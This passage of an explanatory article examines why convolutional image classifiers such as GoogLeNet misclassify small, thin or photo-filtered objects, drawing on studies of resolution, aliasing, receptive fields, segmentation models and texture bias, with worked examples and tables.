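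| 128 | 5.9 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 10.2 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 11.7 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 13.2 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 14.6 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 17.6 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 20.5 | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, the tested size nearest to the prediction. At 448 the network received four times as many pixels as at 224 but did slightly worse, partly because the last feature map grows from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells, so the averages that reach the final layer fall outside the range it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layers at the new size, and the best result rose to 79.0%, with a crop of 384 pixels.

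The gain at 288 doesn't by itself favour either explanation, because a larger crop has more detail and also shows objects at a more familiar size. Changing the training size is more informative, because the test crop keeps the same pixels. On 224-pixel test crops, training at 160 gave better results than training at 224. Even a network trained at 128, with its last layers retrained, reached 77.1%, against 77.0% for the network trained at 224 throughout. Some of the errors under the standard recipe therefore occurred because objects appeared at unfamiliar sizes, in crops that held enough of the object to classify it.

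Other networks show the same mismatch. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports that networks trained at several resolutions at once tend to gain accuracy at the higher resolutions and lose it at the lowest, and that reducing the mismatch shrank both effects. In a follow-up, also called *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied their correction to the EfficientNet family and found that the improvement also held on ImageNetV2.

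Small objects have another problem in training that these averages don't show. A random crop can miss a tiny object completely, and the program still gives the crop the object's label. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the photograph, the chance that a crop includes it equals the crop's share of the area, which averages 54%. For photographs of very small ants, nearly half of the training crops labelled "ant" would then contain no ant. Photographers tend to put their subjects near the middle, so the true share without an ant is probably lower.

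All these corrections reduce error only modestly. Going from 224 to 384 pixels and retraining the last layers cut the error rate from 23% to 21%. The benefit may be larger for small objects, because the average ImageNet object fills more than a third of its picture and already has more than enough pixels. But the best model in the comparison by Shankar and colleagues was a network that Touvron's team had corrected in this way after it was trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. It still trailed the best person on inanimate objects.

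Results from a later network limit how many of GoogLeNet's errors can be explained by too little information in the crop. The Instagram-trained network, before its correction, had a top-5 error of 2.4% with a single 224-pixel crop. On the same validation images, GoogLeNet's error was 10.07% with one network and one crop. At least three quarters of GoogLeNet's single-crop errors were therefore on photographs that the later network classified correctly from a crop of the same size, perhaps sometimes by using the surroundings rather than the object. The view could still hold for small objects, because GoogLeNet's errors on small and thin objects came to only 1.5% of the images. All of them could in principle be among the 2.4% that the later network also missed.

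### GoogLeNet's 144 crops

Besides averaging over 144 crops, Szegedy and colleagues averaged over seven networks, and they measured how much each step helped.

| Networks | Crops per network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 144 | 6.67% |

Using more crops removed about a fifth of a single network's errors without an oracle. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2014) describes an earlier contest entry, from 2013, that also averaged over extra views and added networks for higher-resolution images.

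Cropping can't have hidden the small objects that GoogLeNet missed in 2014, because its three overlapping squares cover the whole photograph. A single central crop of a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels would discard a strip about 340 pixels wide on each side, and an ant in that strip would be lost.

They do much less to rule out the version about resizing. Even at the largest scale, the ant is 14 pixels long instead of 10. At most 30 of the 144 crops are at that scale, and some of those miss the ant. In 24 others, the program shrinks a whole square to 224 pixels, which leaves the ant 9 pixels long. The program then averages the scores from all the crops, which dilutes those from the best ones. Szegedy and colleagues also tried taking the highest score over the crops, which ought to suit an object that is clear in only one of them, but the results were worse. A crop taken from the original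 at full size would have magnified the ant almost six times, but the contest entry didn't use such crops. Some vision-language models now do, by cutting a large picture into magnified tiles.

### What Karpathy saw

Comparing the network with Karpathy would be unfair if he saw the photographs at a higher resolution than the network did. Neither he nor Russakovsky and colleagues give the size of the image on his labelling page, so readers can't tell how much more detail he had.

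If the page showed a 2,000-pixel photograph at full size, he saw the ant at 60 pixels, and the extra detail might explain much of his lack of errors on small objects. If the page shrank the photograph to fit a column 500 pixels wide, the ant was 15 pixels long for him and up to 14 for GoogLeNet, so the difference in resolution would explain almost none of it. Russakovsky and colleagues mention barely visible quill feathers, which suggests that he too sometimes had little detail to work with.

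Showing people the same 224-pixel crops that the network receives would settle whether the input holds too little of the object. If people could still name the ant from its 35 or so pixels, the fault would have to lie after the input, in the network itself, which shrinks its feature maps by another factor of 32.

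## The view that the network's operations lose small and thin things

The second explanation is that the network's operations lose small and thin objects, even ones that are clear in the crop. GoogLeNet halves the image's width and height five times, from 224 pixels to 7 cells, and then averages over all 49 cells. These steps may remove an ant entirely, so that photographs with and without it produce the same numbers from some layer onwards. Or they may weaken its effect, so that it still changes the numbers but by too little to affect the answer. In either case, a network that shrinks its maps differently should make fewer of these errors on the same crops.

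### A rope one pixel wide

The shrunken rope in the jetty photograph is one pixel wide and has a value of 200 against a background of 10, a contrast of 190. The table shows how much of that contrast remains after shrinking the picture in each of four simple ways.

| Operation on the pixels | Rope in an even column | Rope in an odd column |
|---|---|---|
| Average over blocks 2 pixels wide | 95 | 95 |
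| Average over blocks 4 pixels wide | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Keep only the even columns | 190 | 0 |
| Keep the larger of each 2 pixels | 190 | 190 |

A block four pixels wide across the rope averages (200 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 57.5, which is 47.5 above the background, a quarter of the original contrast. A single-pixel speck would keep a sixteenth of its contrast in a 4 by 4 block. Keeping every second column without averaging either preserves the rope completely or drops it, depending on its position.

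A convolution with a stride of two does the same to a feature map. The line detector described earlier gives 1,140 when its centre is on the rope and zero everywhere else. If the centre lands only on even columns and the rope is in an odd one, the whole map is zero.

Max pooling, the last row of the table, never drops a bright rope, but it fills gaps. If a fence has bright wires one pixel wide with one-pixel gaps between them, every pair of pixels contains a wire, so the fence becomes a solid sheet.

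GoogLeNet has some protection against these losses. Its first layer has 64 kernels, so one that responds to a line slightly off-centre can detect a rope that another misses. That layer turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816 (112 × 112 × 64), so it doesn't have to discard anything. A rope that leans by one pixel every 20 rows is in an even column for half its length, so it would survive as a dashed line. Whether the detail is kept depends on the weights, and therefore on training.

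Dilution is more of a problem in the final averaging. Suppose one map responds to ants and has a value of 10 in a single cell, while another responds to stems and has 10 in each of 20 cells. If all other cells are zero, their averages over the 49 cells are 0.2 and 4.1. The final layer can compensate by giving the ant map a larger weight, but that also magnifies any stray response elsewhere in the map. A rope that runs across the whole crop passes through at least seven cells, so the averaging dilutes it less.

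### Shifts of one pixel

Losses from skipped columns are a case of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid disappears or turns into a false, coarser pattern. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films. According to the sampling theorem, a grid can represent a repeating pattern faithfully only if it has at least two samples per repeat. Stripes that alternate every pixel repeat every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel leaves one sample per repeat, and the stripes become all light or all dark.

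If aliasing affects a network's answers, moving a photograph by one pixel should sometimes change them. Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* with 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six trained CNNs. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel diagonally, the top answer of the VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs. They then shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-pixel square and moved it by one pixel. This changed the same networks' answers for 11% to 29% of the photographs, although people can't see the difference between the two versions.

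This problem gets worse as strides combine across layers. The network is exactly stable only under shifts that are a multiple of its total stride in both directions. InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, has a total stride of 60, so only one shift in 3,600 meets this condition. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the feature maps from intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

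In the test with shrunken photographs, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time when the photograph nearly filled the square, and about 30% of the time for the more modern networks when the photograph was 100 pixels wide. Azulay and Weiss found that this had more to do with training than with the small size of the objects. The networks had learned to be stable only on familiar kinds of picture. Most of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face, so a distant terrier is unfamiliar. For ordinary crops that closely resembled training pictures, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer, but for the least typical crops it did so nearly 30% of the time.

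A changed answer is also not always a new error, since the first answer may have been wrong. In another experiment, Azulay and Weiss trained two small CNNs on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. One had no strides above one, so it skipped no values, and its answers were perfectly stable when the pictures were shifted. Skipping values made the other network's answers less stable, but both networks were about 80% accurate.

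### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) applied this inside CNNs by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, and the second keeps every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so he put a small blur between the two.

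His example is a row of eight values, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the pattern is gone. With the blur, the first result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the second is 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These are much closer together, although the second has still lost the pattern.

Zhang retrained several networks on ImageNet with this change. The table gives the results for his widest blur, with weights in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Consistency is how often a network gives the same answer for two random shifts of a photograph.

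| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, standard | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 56.58% | 78.18% | 82.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74% | 71.38% | 85.11% | 88.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | 77.04% | 89.20% | 91.31% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.92% | 89.81% | 91.74% |

Accuracy rose even though blurring removes detail, which suggests that aliasing was doing some harm. But the ResNet-50 still made 96% as many errors as before. Zhang did not separate the results by object size, so it is unclear whether the gain came from small objects. He also left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unchanged, because running it at full resolution would take too much computation. A line one pixel wide in the crop is most likely to be lost in that layer, so his results may understate how much full anti-aliasing could help with thin objects.

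The same change reduced the ResNet-50's average error from 60.6% to 58.1% on ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. The gains were among the largest for noise and pixelation, which are mostly fine detail that an internal blur smooths away.

Blurring only partly solves the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs in a black square, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They give an example with a single bright value in a row of zeros, which could be a cross-section of the rope. The 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blur spreads it out, and sampling then leaves either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on its position. Both rows add up to 8, so a final average would be the same for both. But if the next layer sets everything below 5 to zero, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps its 6. The network then detects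 the rope in only one of the two positions.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that this kind of blurring does not fully prevent aliasing, even in theory, and proposes a stricter method. However, a network that uses the stricter method several times may again react to shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic changes to an image.

However, aliasing is a poor explanation for the errors GoogLeNet made in 2014. Aliasing makes an object disappear at some positions and reappear at others, and the contest entry averaged its predictions over 144 crops with different positions and sizes. If the network missed an ant in one crop because of an unlucky alignment, it should have detected the ant in others. The average would miss the ant only if the network did badly on most of the crops.

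### How much of the crop each cell uses

By the end of a deep CNN, each cell's receptive field is larger than the crop, so one cell could in principle combine an ant's pixels with all the pixels around it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most pixels in that field have almost no influence on the cell. They measured influence by how much the cell's value changes when a pixel changes slightly.

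A central pixel has more influence because it can reach the cell by more routes. With two layers of kernels three pixels wide, all weights equal to one and a stride of one, five pixels in a row can affect the output, through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. A third layer makes it seven pixels, with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. As layers are added, the numbers approach a bell curve. For *n* layers of kernels with width *k*, its standard deviation is

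√(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12).

For 20 layers of kernels three pixels wide, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, so nearly all the influence comes from a span of about 15 pixels, though the full field is 41 pixels wide. With 80 layers, the full field is about four times as wide, but the effective field only doubles.

Strides and training both widen the effective field. In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide. Training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150, after which it covered about 7% of the full field's area.

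This makes it less likely that the convolutions lose a small object in its surroundings. GoogLeNet's cells are only 32 pixels apart, so if its effective fields are similar in size, they overlap heavily and every ant is near the centre of at least one. Luo and colleagues conclude that a lot of local information survives many layers of convolution. A narrow field is more of a disadvantage when a fishing rod runs across the whole crop, because no single cell responds strongly to both ends, or when the network must use a table some distance away to recognise a ping-pong ball.

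### Looking for a 3 among 400 other digits

Photographs of small objects usually differ from other photographs in several ways at once. For *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) instead made their own pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. They scattered digits over a blank canvas, and a CNN had to classify each picture by whether it contained a 3. Half the pictures contained exactly one 3, and the rest had none.

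The digits stayed at 28 pixels while the canvas grew, so the network always received the 3 at full resolution. Any loss of detail therefore happened inside the network, not during resizing.

| Width of the canvas | Object-to-image ratio | Other digits in a picture with a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.1% | 2 |
| 128 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 25 |
| 512 | 0.3% | 100 |
| 1,024 | 0.075% | 400 |

Pawlowski and colleagues used 11,276 pictures for training, 1,972 for validation and 4,040 for testing for each canvas. They tried 48 designs, which combined three receptive fields, four network sizes and four ways of pooling the final map. They trained each design six times from different random starting weights.

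The best design did reasonably well when the ratio was above about 0.3%. Below that, accuracy was poor or no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The average ping-pong ball in ImageNet's detection set, at 1.5%, is well above this limit. The ant in the earlier example covers about 0.07% of its crop, about the same share as the 3 on the largest canvas.

The team ran the same kind of test on microscope images of lymph node tissue, where the network had to detect the spread of breast cancer. The limit was higher there, at about 1%. But each training set contained only 20 to 235 different lesions, which the team cropped repeatedly, so a shortage of examples may explain much of the difference.

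Four factors changed the results.

- **Training data.** The team tried between 1,400 and 22,552 pictures of digits. More pictures gave better accuracy, especially at low ratios, and the number needed for a given accuracy rose steeply as the ratio fell. The largest set reused the same 3s, so any gain from the last doubling came from new arrangements and not from new handwriting.
- **Size of the network.** With 11,276 training pictures of digits, networks with more kernels did better, and again the gain was larger at low ratios. With about 3,000 pictures, larger networks did not help. The team suggests that a larger network can learn to ignore more of the clutter.
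- **Receptive field.** Fields of 33 and 177 pixels, which are wider than a digit, clearly beat a field of 9 pixels. On the tissue images the 9-pixel field was best, probably because cancer shows in the fine texture and wider fields pick up misleading patterns.
- **Final pooling.** All four methods did about equally well on large digits. At low ratios, keeping the maximum of each final map worked best, as the dilution argument predicts. On the tissue with the smallest lesions, however, averaging and a learned weighting did best.

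GoogLeNet averages its final feature maps, which the last result suggests is a poor method for tiny objects. But at the lowest ratios, none of the 48 designs did better than guessing when the amount of data was fixed, so changing the pooling was not enough.

The effect of training data is the best argument against blaming the network's operations. A network with the same strides and pooling did better after training on more pictures, so those operations cannot have erased the 3 in the pictures it newly got right. Before that, it lacked weights that carried information about the 3 through to the output. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training pictures per class, and in most of them the object is large. GoogLeNet was therefore trained on far fewer small ants than these networks were on 3s.

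Some networks failed even on their training pictures. To find out why, Pawlowski and colleagues replaced the digits with random noise and gave each noise picture a label to memorise. Every design memorised the noise pictures, but most failed to memorise the same number of digit pictures at low ratios. The networks had enough capacity, so in these cases training failed to find weights that worked, whether or not the networks' operations also lost detail.

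The lowest ratios are also harder because the number of other digits grows with the canvas. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of mistaking any single digit for a 3. A picture without a 3 has three digits on the smallest canvas, which gives a 3% chance of a false alarm, and 401 digits on the largest, which gives a 98% chance. A person would also find 401 digits harder than three, though the team did not test people. A canvas with only one small digit would separate the effect of size from the effect of clutter.

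### Hairs, wires and branches

Few tests compare how well a classifier names thin objects with how well it names thicker objects of the same area. The 2014 comparison grouped "very small or thin" objects together, and the ImageNet contest did not measure thinness. The better evidence comes from segmentation, which is harder than naming because the model has to mark the object's pixels. These results show which details a network has trouble using, but a model can mark a coat hanger's pixels badly and still recognise it, so they don't show which objects it would misname.

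Much of this work concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023. A user points to an object or draws a box around it, and SAM returns a mask of the object's pixels. SAM uses a vision transformer instead of a CNN, but it also works on coarse grids. It resizes each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, encodes it as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and draws the mask at 256 by 256 before enlarging it. Each mask cell is therefore four pixels wide, so a wire one pixel wide fills a quarter of every cell it runs through.

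The usual score for a mask is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true masks share divided by the total area they cover together. It can hide serious errors on thin structures. Suppose a kite has a body of 100 by 100 pixels and a line 500 pixels long and 2 wide. A model that masks the body exactly but leaves out the line still scores 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

The score can also rank two masks of a single wire in the wrong order. If the wire is 500 pixels long and 2 wide, a mask with a 10-pixel gap scores 98%, though it shows two wires. An unbroken mask shifted one pixel sideways scores 33%, but it may be far more useful to someone inspecting a power line or tracing a blood vessel.

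A boundary score compares only the pixels near each outline. With a band 5 pixels wide, the kite without its line scores about 66% instead of 91%, because the whole line counts as boundary while most of the body does not. But the wire with a gap still scores 98%, since all its pixels are near an edge. Counting the separate pieces in each mask would reveal the break.

### Segmentation models on thin objects

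SAM learned from 1.1 billion masks but often misses or breaks thin structures. Ke, Ye and colleagues (2023) show an example in *Segment Anything in High Quality* where it segments the lines of a kite incorrectly, producing a mask with large errors and holes. They built an improved version, HQ-SAM, which keeps all of SAM's weights fixed and adds less than 0.5% more weights. They trained the added weights on 44,320 very precise masks in four hours on eight graphics cards.

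The table gives average scores on three collections. For the middle column, the team trained a new output that used only the features SAM already had for drawing masks. The full HQ-SAM adds features from an early layer and the last layer of the encoder.

| Collection and score | SAM | New output, same features | Full HQ-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinObject-5K, area | 73.6 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| ThinObject-5K, boundary | 61.8 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
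| DIS, area | 62.0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| DIS, boundary | 52.8 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| COIFT, area | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| COIFT, boundary | 86.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

On ThinObject-5K, the new output alone accounted for 13.2 of the 15.9 points gained in area. SAM's features therefore still contained most of the missing detail, but SAM had not learned to use it. Training on other pictures from ThinObject-5K and DIS probably helped HQ-SAM. On COIFT, which was not used in its training, the gain in area was only 2.7 points, though SAM had less room to improve there.

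The improvement didn't extend to small objects. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the score for small objects went from 34.1 with SAM to 33.9 with HQ-SAM, while the score for large ones rose from 63.9 to 66.2. Although thin and small objects may have been grouped together in 2014, a method that helps with one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

A finer grid seems to help with thin structures. *Adapting Segment Anything Model for Power Transmission Corridor Hazard Segmentation* (2025) describes ELE-SAM, which uses mask features of 512 by 512 cells. It beat HQ-SAM on ThinObject-5K by 5.8 points in area and 10.1 in boundary, and on DIS by 9.4 and 7.6. The paper attributes the gain to the finer grid, because these collections contain many mesh-like objects such as iron fences and cable bridges. But ELE-SAM also refines its features in an additional step, so the grid may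 not account for the whole gain.

Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* that sharper grids can't fully solve the problem. They studied "tree-like" objects, which have dense, irregular branches, as the blood vessels of the retina do. Their main measure is the share of an object's pixels that lie within a few pixels of its edge. With their settings, a solid square 100 pixels wide scores 15%, and a wire up to 8 pixels wide scores 100%.

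They first made artificial pictures by cutting shapes from masks of blood vessels and roads, then filling each shape and its background with different textures. They tested SAM, HQ-SAM and the newer SAM 2 on these pictures, each in two sizes. The models produced worse masks for more tree-like shapes, with an average rank correlation of −0.92 between tree-likeness and mask quality, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. HQ-SAM did no better on this measure, at −0.92 and −0.95 for its two sizes.

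With real pictures, the result depended on the kind of object.

| Objects | Average rank correlation between edge share and mask score |
|---|---|
| Fences | −0.86 |
| Branches | −0.84 |
| Logs | −0.82 |
| DIS, mixed objects | −0.69 |
| Hangers | −0.61 |
| Antennas | −0.30 |
| Wires | −0.22 |

These figures probably overstate how well the measure predicts the score for a single picture, because Zhang and colleagues averaged groups of five similar cases before calculating the correlations. The figure for wires is low because the wires in the collection were all about equally tree-like, which left little variation for the scores to reflect, and because the measure gives 100% to every narrow wire and so can't tell them apart. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the models draw wires well.

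The models' typical error was to fill the gaps between branches, as max pooling does with the fence. They rarely left out branches, which is the error that a loss of fine detail would produce. When the branches were far apart, the models filled in less, although the branches were just as thin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resolution alone can't explain the errors, and suggest that the models treat a dense tangle of branches as the texture of one solid object.

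Further training did not remove the pattern. Zhang and colleagues used up to 1,024 examples to retrain the part of SAM that draws masks. Average scores improved, but tree-like objects still did worse than others, even among the training examples. This is compatible with HQ-SAM's large gains, since scores can rise for every kind of object while the gap between them remains. Neither study retrained the encoder, which does most of SAM's computation.

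Models trained from scratch for the task did not have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested IS-Net on DIS and iShape-Inst on the collection that supplied the fences, branches and wires, and neither model got sharply worse as the objects became more tree-like. SAM's training pictures probably contained few such objects, so the team considers the weakness specific to SAM and its relatives rather than a sign that tree-like objects are inherently hard.

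## The view that networks learn cues that filters destroy

A third explanation is that the network learned to rely on texture and colour. Unlike the first two, it can account for GoogLeNet's errors on filtered photographs, in which the object may be large and sharp. ImageNet's training pictures are mostly clear, and in clear pictures texture and exact colour are good clues to the class. A patch of fur or feathers is often enough to tell a cat from a parrot. A network that relies on these clues does well on similar pictures. A photo filter changes texture and colour across the whole picture but usually leaves outlines in place, so it can mislead the network while hardly affecting a person who goes by shape.

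If this view is right, training the same network on different pictures should let it recognize filtered objects, without any change to its layers or input size.

### Fading a photograph of a dog

Suppose a row of six grey pixels crosses from a dog's coat to a pale wall, and a fading filter halves each pixel's value and adds 80.

| | Coat | Coat | Coat | Wall | Wall | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
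| Original | 60 | 80 | 60 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Faded | 110 | 120 | 110 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

Every value has changed, but the largest step is still between the third and fourth pixels, so the dog's outline hasn't moved. That step has shrunk from 120 to 60, and the steps within the fur have shrunk from 20 to 10.

A simple kernel could subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Networks usually add a learned constant, say −15, to each difference and then replace negative results with zero. In the original picture, this gives 5 for the rising step in the fur and 105 for the outline. In the faded picture, it gives 0 and 45, so the trace of the fur is gone but a weaker outline remains.

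Colour can disappear in the same way. If a dog's reddish-brown coat has values of 150 for red, 90 for green and 60 for blue, a kernel that measures red minus green gives 60. A black-and-white filter that uses the standard brightness weights turns all three values into 105, and the kernel then gives 0. The outline usually survives this too, but not always. Grass with values of 90, 120 and 60 becomes 104, so the dog would almost vanish against it, for people as well as networks.

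### People and networks on blurred and noisy pictures

Researchers first compared people and networks on blur and noise, which are cruder than photo filters. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) used pictures of ten dog breeds. Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded one who scored 8% on clear pictures, about what guessing would give. The other 14 averaged 92.9%. They had studied 25 example pictures of each breed and could look at them again during the test.

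The test had 200 photographs, each with five levels of either blur or noise. People saw the most distorted version of each photograph first, and a clearer one only if they answered wrong, so they could not rely on having seen a clear copy. Three CNNs went through the same procedure. They were about as accurate as people on clear pictures but much less accurate on distorted ones. Fine-tuning the networks (training them further) on blurred or noisy pictures improved their accuracy, but people stayed well ahead. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. Dodge and Karam suggested that the kernels may respond to textures, which noise obscures.

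But their collection had only 250 training photographs, so the fine-tuned networks may have had too few examples. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) instead trained networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. They also collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory, across 12 distortions. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and the observer chose one of 16 broad categories such as "dog" or "chair".

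They first tested three networks, including GoogLeNet, that had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. People did much better than the networks on pictures that were rotated, blurred or covered in random noise. They did only slightly better on low-contrast pictures, and about as well as the networks on pictures in greyscale or with opposite colours. These last distortions are the most like photo filters, so the results suggest that the 2014 gap on filtered photographs was smaller than the gap on noise. But colour matters less when choosing between 16 broad categories than between 1,000 classes, some of which differ mainly in the colour of an animal's coat.

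### Training on distortions

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate network on each of several distortions. All had nearly the same design as ResNet-50, and each beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. The design could therefore handle these distortions, and the ordinary networks lacked the right training.

But this training barely transferred to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look alike to people, but a network trained on the first scored no better than guessing on the second. Networks trained on eight distortions, with one of these two kinds of noise left out, did well on all eight but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the kind left out. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

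Adding filtered pictures to the training set may not make a network robust to filters in general, because it may learn those filters and still fail on the next one that an app introduces. High accuracy on a distortion therefore isn't evidence that a network recognises objects the way people do.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, used these answers and later data to compare people with 18 models. They examined which categories people and models confused with each other, and estimated how abruptly recognition breaks down as less information gets through. Standard CNNs broke down more abruptly than people, even at similar accuracy. Networks trained on particular kinds of noise were more accurate than people but broke down more gradually on this measure. Another group of networks trained on distortions came closer to the human pattern but was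 less accurate than people.

### Elephant skin on a cat

If networks rely on texture, they should classify images by texture when texture and shape indicate different objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

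They made 1,280 of these pictures from the same 16 categories and showed them to ten people, who were told there was no right or wrong answer. The table counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture. Many pictures were hard to recognise, so people and networks often gave answers that matched neither.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
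| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a control experiment, people often chose the shape even when the instructions were to ignore it and name the texture.

The researchers suspected that training on ImageNet leads networks to use texture, because local detail is nearly enough to classify its images. Their evidence came from BagNets, which are ResNet-50 networks modified so that each cell of the final feature map depends on only a small square of the picture. A BagNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide and 70.0% with squares 9 pixels wide, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Since a network can reach this accuracy without comparing distant parts of an object, training on ImageNet puts little pressure on it to learn the object's overall shape.

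To remove the useful textures, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, creating Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained first on ordinary ImageNet and then on the stylised pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained only on ordinary pictures. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was still 82.6%, whereas the ordinary network's accuracy on the stylised pictures was only 16.4%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, as this view requires. Such a preference also fits the lower accuracy on untextured classes in the 2014 contest.

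### Shape and robustness come apart

If networks are fragile because they rely on texture, a preference for shape should help them with distortions. The standard test for this is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 distortions to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five strengths. The distortions include noise, blur, snow, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. Networks are not supposed to train on them.

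For each distortion, a network's score is

100 × (its errors added up over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's errors added up over the same strengths),

so AlexNet always scores 100 and lower is better. The average over all 15 distortions was 76.7 for ResNet-50. On clear pictures, ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so distortions remove much of its lead. Its score was 57 for brightness, which is close to the figure for clear pictures, and 71 for contrast. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that distortions added, they found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNets.

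They also wrote that people "can easily deal with new Instagram filters", but they did not measure this.

Dan Hendrycks then ran the test on the networks retrained with stylised pictures. The table shows their average scores and their scores on four of the 15 distortions.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Average | Contrast | Brightness | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
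| ImageNet | 76.7 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet, then Stylized-ImageNet | 77.3 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet, then both | 69.3 | 66.4 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet, then both, then ImageNet again | 73.8 | 67.6 | 55.7 | 71.7 | 75.9 |

The network retrained only on stylised pictures had a strong preference for shape, but on average it did slightly worse than the ordinary network. It was better with changed contrast and much worse with changed brightness, and photo filters often change both. The comparison is a little unfair because the network was also worse on clear pictures, where its errors came to about 92% of AlexNet's. Distortions therefore harmed its performance less relative to its own starting point. Still, training on both stylised and ordinary pictures would work better for classifying filtered photographs.

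Even the gain from training on both may have little to do with shape. Stylised pictures may help simply by adding variety to the training set. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies on this point. Mummadi and colleagues found in 2021 that training on stylised pictures may improve robustness whether or not it increases shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found in 2024 that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network would cope with new kinds of picture. In the comparison by Caglar and colleagues, the shape-biased models also broke down more abruptly than people.

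### Twenty Instagram filters

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested photo filters directly in *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization* by applying each of 20 common Instagram filters to every picture in ImageNet. Some, such as "1977", change the colours only slightly. "Amaro" brightens the centre and darkens the borders, while "Gotham" and "Willow" remove the colour.

An ordinary ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.13% on the original pictures to an average of 67.21% on the filtered ones. It dropped by 29.03 percentage points with "Toaster", the worst filter, by 21.13 with "Gotham", and by about 5 even with the mild "1977". The more a filter changed the network's late feature maps, the more accuracy tended to fall.

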